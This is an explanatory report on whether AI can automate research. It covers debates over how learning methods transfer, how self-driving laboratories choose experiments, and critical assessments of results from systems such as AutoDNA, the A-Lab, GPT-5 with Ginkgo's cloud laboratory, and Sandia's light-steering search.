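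Forethought, a research organisation, argued the other side in 2026. It accepts that a trained model often does badly outside its training, but says the method that produced it can carry over very well. AlphaZero's training method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess cannot play Go. Most language models use a type of network called the transformer, which researchers developed for text and now also use for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved to help people hunt on the savanna, but some people now use it to study string theory.

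Forethought therefore expects automated researchers in a data centre to develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person takes in over a lifetime. With the new method, companies would need much less data from each occupation. If 1,000 people recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience.

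Forethought expects some delays. Models understand today's techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about them, but nobody would have written about a technique an AI system had just invented. Firms might also refuse to share their data. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI systems could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of such a burst of progress in the data centre. It treats a shortage of computing power as a separate problem.

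Both sides expect AI systems to need data from real work, but they disagree about how much, and about whether anyone can develop the learning method without it. Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two methods is better without realistic problems to test them on. Forethought answers that they could develop a method on mathematics and code, then test whether AI systems can also use it to learn an online game, specialised accounting software and a badly designed government computer system. Researchers could add a few physical tasks as a further check.

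Some of Forethought's examples support its case better than others. Chess and Go both have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero's success at both does not show that its method would work with slow or misleading results. Transformers did carry over from text to robots, but Amin and colleagues still needed tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Human learning is the most impressive example, but evolution shaped it in the physical world, where results are often late and confusing, and it later proved useful for abstract problems. Forethought's case requires the reverse, that a method developed on abstract problems will also work in the physical world.

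Reed's argument also has a weakness, because an apprentice plumber begins without the relevant data and gathers enough of it on the job. An AI system that could learn as quickly would still need real work to learn from, but perhaps only for a few months. The models in Albert's worlds likewise began with no data about the hidden laws, and they found many of those laws by producing the data themselves.

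Researchers could test this disagreement by developing several learning methods using only digital tasks and ranking them by how few examples each needs. Without changing the methods, they would then apply them to physical and commercial jobs, such as running a furnace or selling a new product, and count the examples again. If the ranking stayed roughly the same, and the best method needed no more examples than a human beginner, Forethought would be right. If the ranking changed completely, Reed would be right that researchers cannot tell good methods from bad ones by working only in a data centre. The jobs should include some with quick, clear results and some with slow, noisy ones, because a method might carry over only to the first kind.

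Periodic could run a small version of this test. According to Contrary Research, Periodic's founders do not know how well a model trained on superconductors will do with magnets or with more distant subjects such as fluid flow. Forethought would not be surprised if the model did badly with magnets. The result would bear on the dispute only if Periodic also trained a new model on magnets by the same method and counted the experiments the new model needed.

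Some results would take a long time to appear even for a perfect learner. If 1,000 roofers wore cameras for four months, an AI system could study more than 300 years of roofing, but the footage would not show whether any of the new roofs leaked after ten years.

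## How does an automated laboratory choose and run experiments?

In an *automated laboratory*, often called a self-driving laboratory, machines handle the materials and software chooses each new experiment using the results of earlier ones. Automation can't shorten a ten-year test of a roof, but many laboratory experiments need only minutes or hours of chemistry, and much of the delay comes from people having to decide what to try, weigh the ingredients, wait for a free instrument and sleep.

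### Once around the loop

Suppose a chemist wants to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemist sets the goal and the limits, such as keeping the temperature below 100 °C. Software proposes a recipe, say two hours at 70 °C with a little extra catalyst. Another program translates the recipe into instructions for machines, such as which bottle to draw from, how many microlitres to take and when to switch on the heater. Robots carry out the instructions, and an instrument measures the product. Analysis software converts the instrument's signal into a yield, perhaps 58%. The system then updates its predictions for untried recipes and proposes the next one. Researchers call this cycle a *closed loop*.

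The translation step is difficult because scientists describe experiments by their purpose, while machines need every movement specified. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* contrasts a request to measure how an enzyme behaves with the command "move this pipette tip from A1 to B3". At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a program called AutoLabs turns scientists' requests into steps for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples of battery materials. PNNL (2026) reports that researchers can do 5 to 10 times as many experiments with the robot as would be practical by hand.

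Some proposed experiments are impossible, so a program should check them before any equipment moves. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that GPT-5's instructions to a laboratory once included a negative volume of water. Such an error could arise if a mixture must total 20 microlitres but the other ingredients already add up to 22, which leaves minus 2 for water.

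A bad measurement can do more harm than an impossible request, because it looks like a valid result. If a pipette draws in air instead of catalyst, the measured yield may be only 5%, and the system may then avoid a good recipe and everything similar to it.

### Robots that follow a list

Most laboratory robots do not help choose experiments. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces them to drug companies, which built *workcells*, groups of instruments served by a robot, to test large collections of compounds. Such a robot may test 100,000 compounds in an order fixed beforehand, and a surprising result does not change what it tests next. This is *laboratory automation*, in which machines carry out steps that people have specified. Ross King, who led the building of two early robot scientists, says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that automation becomes a self-driving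 laboratory only when the choice and interpretation of experiments are part of the feedback loop.

A laboratory's progress depends on how many experiments it runs in a given time, how much information each one yields, and how efficiently it turns the data into knowledge. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) use these three quantities to compare designs in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*. Faster robots increase only the number of experiments, while a good method of choosing experiments can make each one more informative.

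### From Adam to the mobile chemist

In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues became the first to connect an AI program directly to laboratory equipment. A later system, King's robot scientist Adam, studied yeast. It stored known biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements, for example that a certain gene makes an enzyme the cell needs to produce a certain nutrient. To test this, Adam could grow yeast that lacked the gene, with and without the nutrient. If the yeast grew only with the nutrient, the hypothesis became more probable.

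Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses, taking the cost of each experiment into account. It ran them with its own robots and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. In trials that King and colleagues published in 2004, choosing experiments this way cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as picking at random. They reported Adam's discoveries in 2009, and people confirmed its conclusions by hand.

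Eve, which followed in 2015, searched for drugs. It tested some of the compounds in a collection, learned which chemical features went with success, and used that to pick the next ones, whereas a conventional screen tests every compound. Eve found that a compound with anticancer activity might also work against malaria. King sees Adam as the ancestor of systems that test explanations, and Eve as that of today's self-driving laboratories, most of which search for whatever performs best.

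Both machines kept their instruments within reach of fixed robots. In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool presented a robot that drove around an ordinary laboratory and used instruments at separate benches. It searched for mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water. It could not test every combination of the ten ingredients it varied, so it used Bayesian optimisation to choose which to try. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started from.

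### Looking for the best recipe

*Bayesian optimisation* uses a statistical model to predict the result of every untried recipe and estimate how far off each prediction may be. A scoring rule, the *acquisition function*, combines each prediction with its uncertainty into one score, and the laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score. One common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted yield. The table shows this rule applied to three recipes, before and after the robot runs recipe B.

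| Recipe | Predicted yield before | Score before | Predicted yield after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.52 ± 0.045 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.34 ± 0.134 | 0.61 |

Recipe A has the highest predicted yield, but that prediction is already almost certain. Although B is probably worse, it has about a one-in-six chance of beating A if the prediction errors follow a bell curve, compared with about one in forty for C. B scores highest, so the robot runs it.

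Suppose B gives a measured yield of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.05, half the prediction's uncertainty. Weights are inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty, so the measurement counts four times as much as the prediction, and the new estimate is (0.60 + 4 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.52.

The estimate for C changes too, although nobody has run it. Suppose C uses the same solvent as B, so the model assumes a correlation of 0.5 between its errors for B and C. B's disappointing result then lowers C's predicted yield to 0.34, and A now has the highest score. In a search with thousands of recipes, one result can rule out hundreds of untested recipes in this way. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* describes a 2021 project that used Bayesian optimisation to improve a test of enzyme activity and had to try only 7% of the possible combinations.

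The factor of two in the rule is a choice. The rule would have picked A straight away with a factor below 1.25, and C with a factor above 4. A large factor suits a laboratory that is just starting to explore, and a small one suits a laboratory with only a few experiments left.

The method also needs to be given some chemical knowledge. The most promising recipe may require a temperature at which the solvent boils away, or more of an ingredient than will dissolve. Lee and colleagues describe a growing effort to build such limits into the model so that it doesn't waste experiments on recipes that exceed them.

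### Deciding between explanations

Sometimes a chemist would rather know why the yield has been falling than find a slightly better recipe. Suppose there are two equally likely explanations. Either the catalyst breaks down during the reaction, or damp air is getting into the flask.

One possible experiment is to add fresh catalyst halfway through. If the catalyst is breaking down, the yield has a 90% chance of recovering, and if damp air is to blame, only a 10% chance. Another is to raise the temperature, which has an 80% chance of improving the yield under either explanation. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is

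uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

For the fresh catalyst this comes to 0.53 bits, the same as for the drug trial that is right 90% of the time. Raising the temperature gains no information, because neither result would favour one explanation over the other. Bayesian optimisation might still choose the higher temperature, since it will probably improve the yield.

Adam chose experiments to gain information. Knowing the cause of a problem can help later, because a chemist who learns that damp air is to blame can fix it for every recipe at once. But the higher temperature is the better choice if the chemist only needs one good batch by Friday.

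### Where a language model helps

Either method can choose only among the variables or explanations that someone has listed. If nobody listed stirring speed, Bayesian optimisation will never suggest stirring faster. And if the yield is falling because of a mislabelled bottle, which nobody listed as a possible cause, an experiment can look very informative about catalysts and damp air without bringing the chemist closer to the answer.

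A language model can lengthen the list by finding starting recipes in papers, suggesting a variable that nobody had thought to change, or raising the possibility that an ingredient's supplier has changed. It can also choose experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how researchers at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design successive rounds of experiments for a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that customers submit over the internet. Béchard reports that Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, at prices from $39 a run.

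It is less clear whether a language model should pick the exact temperatures and amounts, since even GPT-6 Astra often failed to repair the simulated greenhouses. A sensible division would have the language model suggest variables and explanations and a statistical method choose the numbers. The statistical method also records why it chose one experiment over another, which makes its mistakes easier to trace.

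### Pumps, wheels and arms

A laboratory's machines determine which experiments it can run. A fixed workcell is fast and repeatable as long as the work stays the same. Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells a more flexible alternative, says that many automated systems sit idle because their builders designed them for one or two procedures.

In a flow reactor, pumps push liquids through narrow tubes, and the ingredients react on the way. A sensor near the end measures the product. To start another experiment, the software only has to change a pump's speed or the temperature of a section of tube, without a robot carrying anything. Flow reactors suit liquids, but solid particles can block the tubes. Lee and colleagues add that compact systems of this kind are hard to adapt to a different type of experiment.

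Mobile robots can carry samples between separate stations, so a laboratory can add a new instrument without rebuilding everything around it. At the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a mobile robot carries samples between the station that makes nanoparticles and the station that tests their electrical behaviour. Such systems need good software to schedule the stations and recover from errors. They also need precise movement, because if a robot sets a vial down a few millimetres out of place, the next machine may fail to grip it.

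A general-purpose robot arm could in principle do whatever a person does at a bench. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, an arm on a motorised rail lifts solutions into analysis instruments, according to AZoM. The team tests the commands with water before letting the system handle real chemicals. Ilke Arslan, one of the project's leaders, told AZoM that the whole system was not yet faster than a human scientist but would work through the night.

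Laboratory glassware is especially hard for robots to handle. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most research on robot handling uses solid, opaque objects, whereas a laboratory robot has to find transparent and reflective ones. It also has to see a liquid's surface to know how deep to lower a pipette. Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBio*, tested vision-language-action models, the type robots now use to fold laundry, on simulated biology tasks and found large gaps in their ability to handle objects precisely and follow instructions.

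With suitable equipment, machines can do delicate work. In 2022 an automated laboratory tried 143 sets of conditions for growing retinal cells and kept the cultures free of contamination. But people still refill the bottles, replace worn parts, clear blockages and decide what the laboratory is for. They also supply tacit knowledge, such as an experienced technician's ability to notice that a pump sounds wrong.

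### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, combines most of these pieces. It makes, copies and reads DNA, which requires many more kinds of instrument than a typical chemical reaction. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six agents, each running on a language model. *Nature* published a later version of the work on 4 November 2026.

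A user types a request in ordinary language. The Experiment Planner drafts a procedure using papers found by the Literature Researcher, and checks with the Reagent Manager whether the ingredients are in stock. The Program Developer writes the control code. The Hardware Executor and Validator schedules the instruments, runs the code and reports the result. If the result is poor, the Hypothesis Proposer suggests a reason, and the Planner tries again.

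In one test the agents had to improve a method of writing DNA. An enzyme adds one chemical letter to a growing strand, a chemical then removes a blocking group so that the strand can accept another letter, and the cycle repeats. The request was for the highest yield in the shortest time, with yield taking priority. The agents made these changes:

| Change | Share of strands that gain the right letter at each step |
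|---|---|
| Wash with lysis buffer | 93.00% |
| Wash with a different buffer (B&W) | 93.98% |
| Add a detergent, Tween-20 | 94.20% |
| Add more cobalt chloride, which helps the enzyme work | 96.23% |
| Add more enzyme and more DNA letters | 98.01% |
| Shorten the reaction | 97.79% |

The shorter reaction lowered the yield, so the agents stopped there. Because errors accumulate along the strand, a small gain in yield per step raises the share of complete strands by much more. At 93% per step, 56% of eight-letter strands would be complete. The team tested the optimised method on an eight-letter strand and measured 97.7% per step, which would make about 83% complete. This result is comparable to the best that human scientists had reached by hand.

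The agents came up with the detergent themselves, without being given a list of variables, which ordinary Bayesian optimisation could not have done. But their search was simple. After choosing a buffer, they made one kind of change at a time and kept what seemed to help, so they could not tell whether the cobalt would have worked as well without the detergent. The detergent improved the yield by only 0.22 percentage points, less than the gap between the 98.01% in the table and the later check, so it may have made no difference.

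The most demanding test was to store a 46-byte quotation attributed to Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. The agents split it among 78 strands of eight letters each. Four letters gave the strand's place in the message, three carried data and one helped to correct errors. The cycle recovered the quotation correctly, taking 162.9 hours, or nearly a week, and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the count in the published version is 11,382 operations.

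If each step in a 9,365-step sequence like this worked 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the run, only about one run in 12,000 would succeed. A laboratory therefore has to prevent errors or recover from them. When the Program Developer wrote code for a simpler test, which detects particular genetic sequences in a sample, it left out the step that moves the ingredients into the wells. It caught the error when it checked the code against the instrument descriptions. Otherwise the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent also worked out that the tubes needed lids during heating, though the request had not mentioned them.

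On another occasion, three users wanted to run experiments at once, but the heater one of them needed was already in use. The agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead, which can also hold samples at a steady temperature. With the instruments shared this way, all three jobs took 304 minutes, compared with 473 if they had run one after another.

Software can detect all of these problems in code or in a schedule. Wu and colleagues suspect that most of AutoDNA's remaining errors occur because the magnetic beads holding the DNA clump together, a physical problem that AutoDNA did not solve. They say that people intervened in the week-long run only to refill ingredients. In everyday use, people also maintain the machines, and the system can do only the kinds of experiment its equipment allows, as 中村 (2026) points out in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*.

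### Getting instruments to work together

AutoDNA's agents needed descriptions of the instruments to write working code. Each description, which Wu and colleagues call an *atomic service*, combines a command with a plain-language explanation. The thermal cycler has two, one to set the temperature and one to start. When the team withheld these descriptions, the Program Developer produced only a vague outline that no machine could follow.

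Most laboratories have no such descriptions. Manufacturers use different commands and file formats, and even making a microscope's camera work with its moving stage can require custom software, according to R&D World. Linking 25 instruments directly to one another can take up to 300 connections, one for each pair. With a shared format, each instrument needs only one piece of connecting software.

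On 27 August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of such a format, the *Model Hardware Standard*, which it began developing with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says that connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and that the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. The standard works with AI models from any company. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reports that one aim is to keep scientists from depending on a single supplier.

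The connecting software, or *driver*, gives every device the same basic commands. "Read" might fetch the temperature of a heater, and "write" might set it. Some facts, such as the weight of a robot arm, which affects how it can move safely, do not appear in a device's own software. They may be in a paper manual or known only to the technician. ITWeb's *Anthropic's model allows AI agents to control devices* explains that users can type in these facts or have an AI agent interview them about their equipment. The driver then produces a file that lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent may change and which safety limits apply. For fast or lengthy work, the agent can write a whole sequence of commands in advance, so the machines do not wait while it reasons about each step.

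Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to connect a robot arm, cameras, a liquid dispenser and an instrument that reads samples. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that this took eight hours instead of the usual weeks. When the researchers deliberately created six faults, the system blocked all of them before anything moved.

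QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used the standard to improve how a laser returns to its correct frequency after losing it. Its engineers had spent months on a script that took 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time. Four copies of Claude rewrote the procedure overnight, and the new version took six seconds and worked in 99.3% of 700 trials. The problem was well suited to a closed loop because each attempt took seconds, used up no ingredients and had a clear result.

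These are early results from a small group of users. The standard cannot help with an instrument that has no programmable interface, and it can't give a model a good sense of what is happening in the room. At the drug company Genentech, Claude successfully adjusted how fast a machine transferred liquids of different thickness. But when bubbles formed in the liquid, it kept sending the same command to clear them until a person explained that the problem was the liquid, not the code.

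## What have automated laboratories found, and how sound are the results?

An automated laboratory can run for a week with little help, as AutoDNA did, and still report something that is wrong or already known. Six projects since 2023 give a fair idea of what such laboratories have achieved. Two improved an existing process, two tried to make things that a computer had proposed, and two looked for patterns that nobody had described. An improved process only has to beat the old one in a fair test. Someone who claims a new material also has to show that it differs from every known one, and a new pattern has to appear again when somebody checks.

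### A cheaper way to make protein

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory worked for six months on *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the contents, called the *lysate*, which include the machinery that builds proteins. They mix the lysate with DNA for the protein they want, along with sugars, salts, amino acids and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

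OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates to make one protein as cheaply as possible. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount by its brightness. GPT-5 designed the mixtures in six rounds and received the measurements after each one.

The team compared its results with a recipe that another group, Olsen and colleagues, had published in August 2025. The comparison uses

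cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre.

The cheapest of GPT-5's recipes cost 40% less per gram than Olsen's mixture and had a 27% higher yield. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 a gram. GPT-5's recipe cost about $1,283 a litre and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, or $422 a gram.

Part of this saving came from the laboratory's standard procedure rather than from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the standard procedure put the same amounts of both into every mixture, and that these amounts were smaller than Olsen's. If the yield had stayed at 2.4 grams, this change alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram and accounted for roughly half of the total saving. But GPT-5's recipes got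 more protein out of less lysate, and they also cut the cost of the other chemicals from $60 to $26 per gram of protein.

People contributed to the higher yield too. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and prepared better lysate. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more of the laboratory's data and Olsen's paper. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but with all these changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one helped. Olsen's figures came from a different laboratory with its own lysate, so nobody can tell how much those differences affected the comparison either.

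The human staff wrote the programs that controlled the machines, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought chemicals that GPT-5 had specified. When measurements of the same mixture varied too much, they changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also did the final tests by hand, in small tubes. The tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' plates, which greatly affects the yield. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates. Another recipe, at $430 a gram, yielded 0.72 grams per litre in plates, compared with about 0.25 for Olsen's, though its repeated measurements varied widely.

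Before it had seen Olsen's paper, GPT-5 identified the building blocks of RNA as much of the cost of the chemicals and suggested cheaper forms of them, along with ribose and potassium phosphate. Olsen's group had independently found that these ingredients were the key to a cheap mixture. This is the strongest sign that GPT-5 was using knowledge of chemistry. GPT-5 also made a few elementary mistakes. In one of the 480 plates it designed for the six rounds, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein.

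GPT-5's explanations of its results are less certain than the results. In the last round, for example, mixtures with the ingredient spermidine typically yielded 0.253 grams per litre and those without it 0.131. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from spermidine. The team considers this and similar explanations plausible but wants more experiments.

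It is also unclear how widely the recipes will work. The team tried one of them on twelve other proteins. A standard test detected six, a more sensitive test detected three more, and neither detected the remaining three. A laboratory that needs a different protein may have to repeat part of the search.

### Brighter crystals in twelve hours

Researchers at North Carolina State University ran a smaller search for lead-free crystals that emit light. The crystals are sheets a few billionths of a metre thick, and their brightness depends on the amounts of the ingredients, the temperature and the reaction time. The university's closed-loop system, PoLARIS, uses a flow reactor in which each recipe reacts inside its own droplet.

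PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. People chose the ingredients and the goal. The announcement calls the resulting crystals the best of their kind but does not say how much brighter they are. The researchers also used flowing droplets to study which ingredients react first, which may help them with related crystals.

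### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley had the harder task of making compounds it had never made before, rather than improving a recipe that worked. Databases of quantum calculations listed the compounds as stable, and they also had to remain stable in air because the robots handle powders in the open.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, much as a chemist would start from a recipe for a similar compound, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured its X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product was the target, another program proposed new recipes based on which intermediate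 compounds had formed.

The original paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. With some extra grinding and heating by people, the total came to 43. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none of them was new. They counted the problems in the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

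| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure in the analysis is not the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the atoms are in order | 24 |
| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

Some samples had several of these problems, and only one had none. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the X-ray data from published graphs, and they do not claim their own interpretations are final.

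### How an X-ray pattern can mislead

To identify a powder, a program starts with a candidate structure and calculates the X-ray pattern it would produce. It then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A different structure might match equally well, so a good match does not prove that the powder has the candidate structure.

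Many of the A-Lab's difficulties came from *atomic disorder*, in which different elements are scattered at random among the same positions in a crystal. For example, if a crystal contains three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, the nickel atoms could occupy every fourth metal position, or they could be scattered at random. Chemists have known many disordered materials like this for decades. But the usual quantum calculations require a definite atom at each position, so databases of predictions list ordered versions of these materials, which can look like new compounds.

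Ordering the atoms in a material often adds peaks to its X-ray pattern, because positions that are the same on average in a random mixture become different. One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, should have had an extra peak near 21 degrees if its atoms were ordered, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing of the atoms also fitted a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture with one part nickel in four should have a width of about 4.214 − 0.042/4 = 4.203, which matches the value measured for the A-Lab's sample. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides.

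In other cases, X-rays cannot reliably distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the random one. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two hardly changes the pattern. For one of the A-Lab's compounds of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, the ordered and random versions should give almost identical patterns. The measurement therefore provides almost no evidence of which version the robots had made, but chemists had already reported the random one in the 1980s.

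Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also check whether known materials could explain the data. A program that only measures how well the target fits can miss a simpler explanation. When two candidates have nearly the same X-ray pattern, telling them apart requires another kind of measurement.

### What the correction changed

In January 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They had removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four undecided. The confirmed 36 are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had counted.

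The correction also explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper counts a target as made even if some of its atoms are out of order, so a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides can qualify as a success.

The two groups are therefore partly answering different questions. Szymanski and colleagues asked whether the A-Lab had made roughly the compound it was aiming for, while Leeman and colleagues asked whether anyone had made it before. They also interpret some of the X-ray patterns differently. Leeman and colleagues thought known compounds could explain many of them, while Szymanski and colleagues say all 36 patterns make sense only if the target is present. Many samples also contain a good deal of other material. Chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before announcing a new compound, because it is difficult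 to measure the composition of one ingredient in a mixture.

The A-Lab has been better at making powders than at discovering materials. It made some version of 36 of its 57 unfamiliar targets. Of the 17 targets it missed, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and others pointed to mistakes in the calculations. For example, every attempt to make one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen produced a simpler, well-known compound of the same elements, which the calculations had wrongly rated as very unstable.

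There is a similar dispute over disorder involving MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates crystal structures. It predicted a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, and chemists then made a version with the two metals mixed at random. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) argues that this is a compound researchers reported in 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data. The 1972 formula has a different ratio of tantalum to chromium, so the argument depends on a detailed comparison of the crystals. If the argument is correct, MatterGen had proposed one of its training examples in a form that looked new.

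### A reaction found in October

In October 2026, Google and Molecule.one asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, to find a new way of joining two common chemical building blocks. The reaction would remove a nitrogen atom from between them, leaving two carbon atoms bonded together. Chemists who make drugs need many bonds of this kind.

The project started on 2 October, and the AI systems produced an idea within three days. On 12 October they planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, according to РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*. Chemists corrected the plan, and robots carried it out, but the nitrogen did not move. The chemists then discovered that two ingredients in nearly all of the experiments were incompatible, which both they and the AI systems had missed.

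One experiment that happened to leave out the troublesome ingredient had worked. The chemists and the AI systems based a new plan on that experiment, and 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that six of seven final attempts worked with every step in a single container, which should make the reaction cheaper to use. By 1 November the team had shown that it worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

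The team repeated the reaction with many different ingredients, which is good evidence that it works. The project is weaker evidence that AI systems can manage such work alone, because chemists found the fault that had ruined the first plan, and the AI systems invented facts when they summarised scientific papers.

### Nine tests of 1,933 hypotheses

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ross King's group has updated its robot scientist Eve with language models and used it to study yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A logic program searched these facts for patterns, and a statistical method linked the patterns to measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.

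Yeast strains sensitive to lithium tended to contain little arginine, an amino acid, so the system predicted that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium. It was predicting the effect of an intervention from a correlation. Biologists had removed genes from the strains but had not varied the amount of arginine themselves, so low arginine might have been a side effect of whatever made the strains sensitive.

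Language models turned the chosen hypotheses into experiments, which robots carried out. In the lithium experiment, the yeast took up the extra arginine, but this made little difference to the yeast's survival.

The team examined nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with results it already had. Three of the effects on survival went in the predicted direction, three went the opposite way and three were unclear. Random guessing would also be expected to get half of the six clear effects right, but the sample is too small to say whether the system can do better.

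Each hypothesis also predicted that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the yeast cells. Only one of the nine was right about both the level and the effect. Extra arginine built up in the cells and made caffeine more harmful to them. In another case, extra glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, as predicted, but the level of glutamate in the cells did not rise, so the greater sensitivity may have had a different cause.

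The wrong predictions still led to some interesting results. Lysine was predicted to make yeast more vulnerable to very sugary water, but it protected the yeast. The team also tested whether glutamate affected resistance to formic acid and included alanine only for comparison, but alanine was much more protective. The system also used its measurements to propose a follow-up, predicting that a substance called aminoadipate would help against formic acid. It did, but only partly.

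People defined the kinds of question the system could investigate, mixed the solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and checked that the experiments were safe. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes King as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the broader meaning of the results. The results add several small facts about yeast, most of which no other laboratory has confirmed yet.

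### A new way to steer light

The clearest example of a new pattern comes from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. An LED sends light in many directions, and engineers normally aim it with lenses or reflectors. Sandia's physicists use a chip with light-emitting structures smaller than a wavelength of light. Shining a laser pattern on the chip briefly changes how it bends light, which steers some of the light it emits. In 2023 they did this with sawtooth patterns, which act like a *grating*, a surface with fine regular lines that deflects light to one side.

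In *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission beyond conventional Fourier optics*, Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2025) used software to search for better patterns. Each pattern consists of 3,840 numbers, far too many to vary separately. The team therefore trained a neural network to generate patterns from a few numbers, and used Bayesian optimisation to adjust those few. After each trial, a detector measured the share of light that went in the desired direction.

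The system ran 300 experiments in about five hours, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Self-Driving Lab Finds Strategy for Light Control*. Over a range of 74 degrees, it sent 2.2 times as much of the light in the desired direction, on average, as the sawtooth patterns did. The "fourfold" improvement in the paper's summary comes from the largest gain, which was 3.77 times at 14.4 degrees. The search was too short to rule out better patterns.

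When the researchers looked at the best patterns, they saw that each combined a straight slope, as in a grating, with a curve, as in a lens:

y = ax² + bx.

Here y is the height of the pattern at position x, a is the strength of the lens and b is the strength of the grating. To check this, they set a and b directly and measured the result for many combinations. Light went where they wanted when a and b had the same sign, but not when a and b had opposite signs.

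This result is more reliable than a single good pattern because the researchers stated a rule and tested it across many settings. But it was people who noticed the rule, and they had also set up the search in a way that made the rule easier to find. The earlier version of the paper, *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission* (Desai, Addamane and colleagues, 2024), says that the network's 50,000 training patterns already included straight slopes and lens-like curves.

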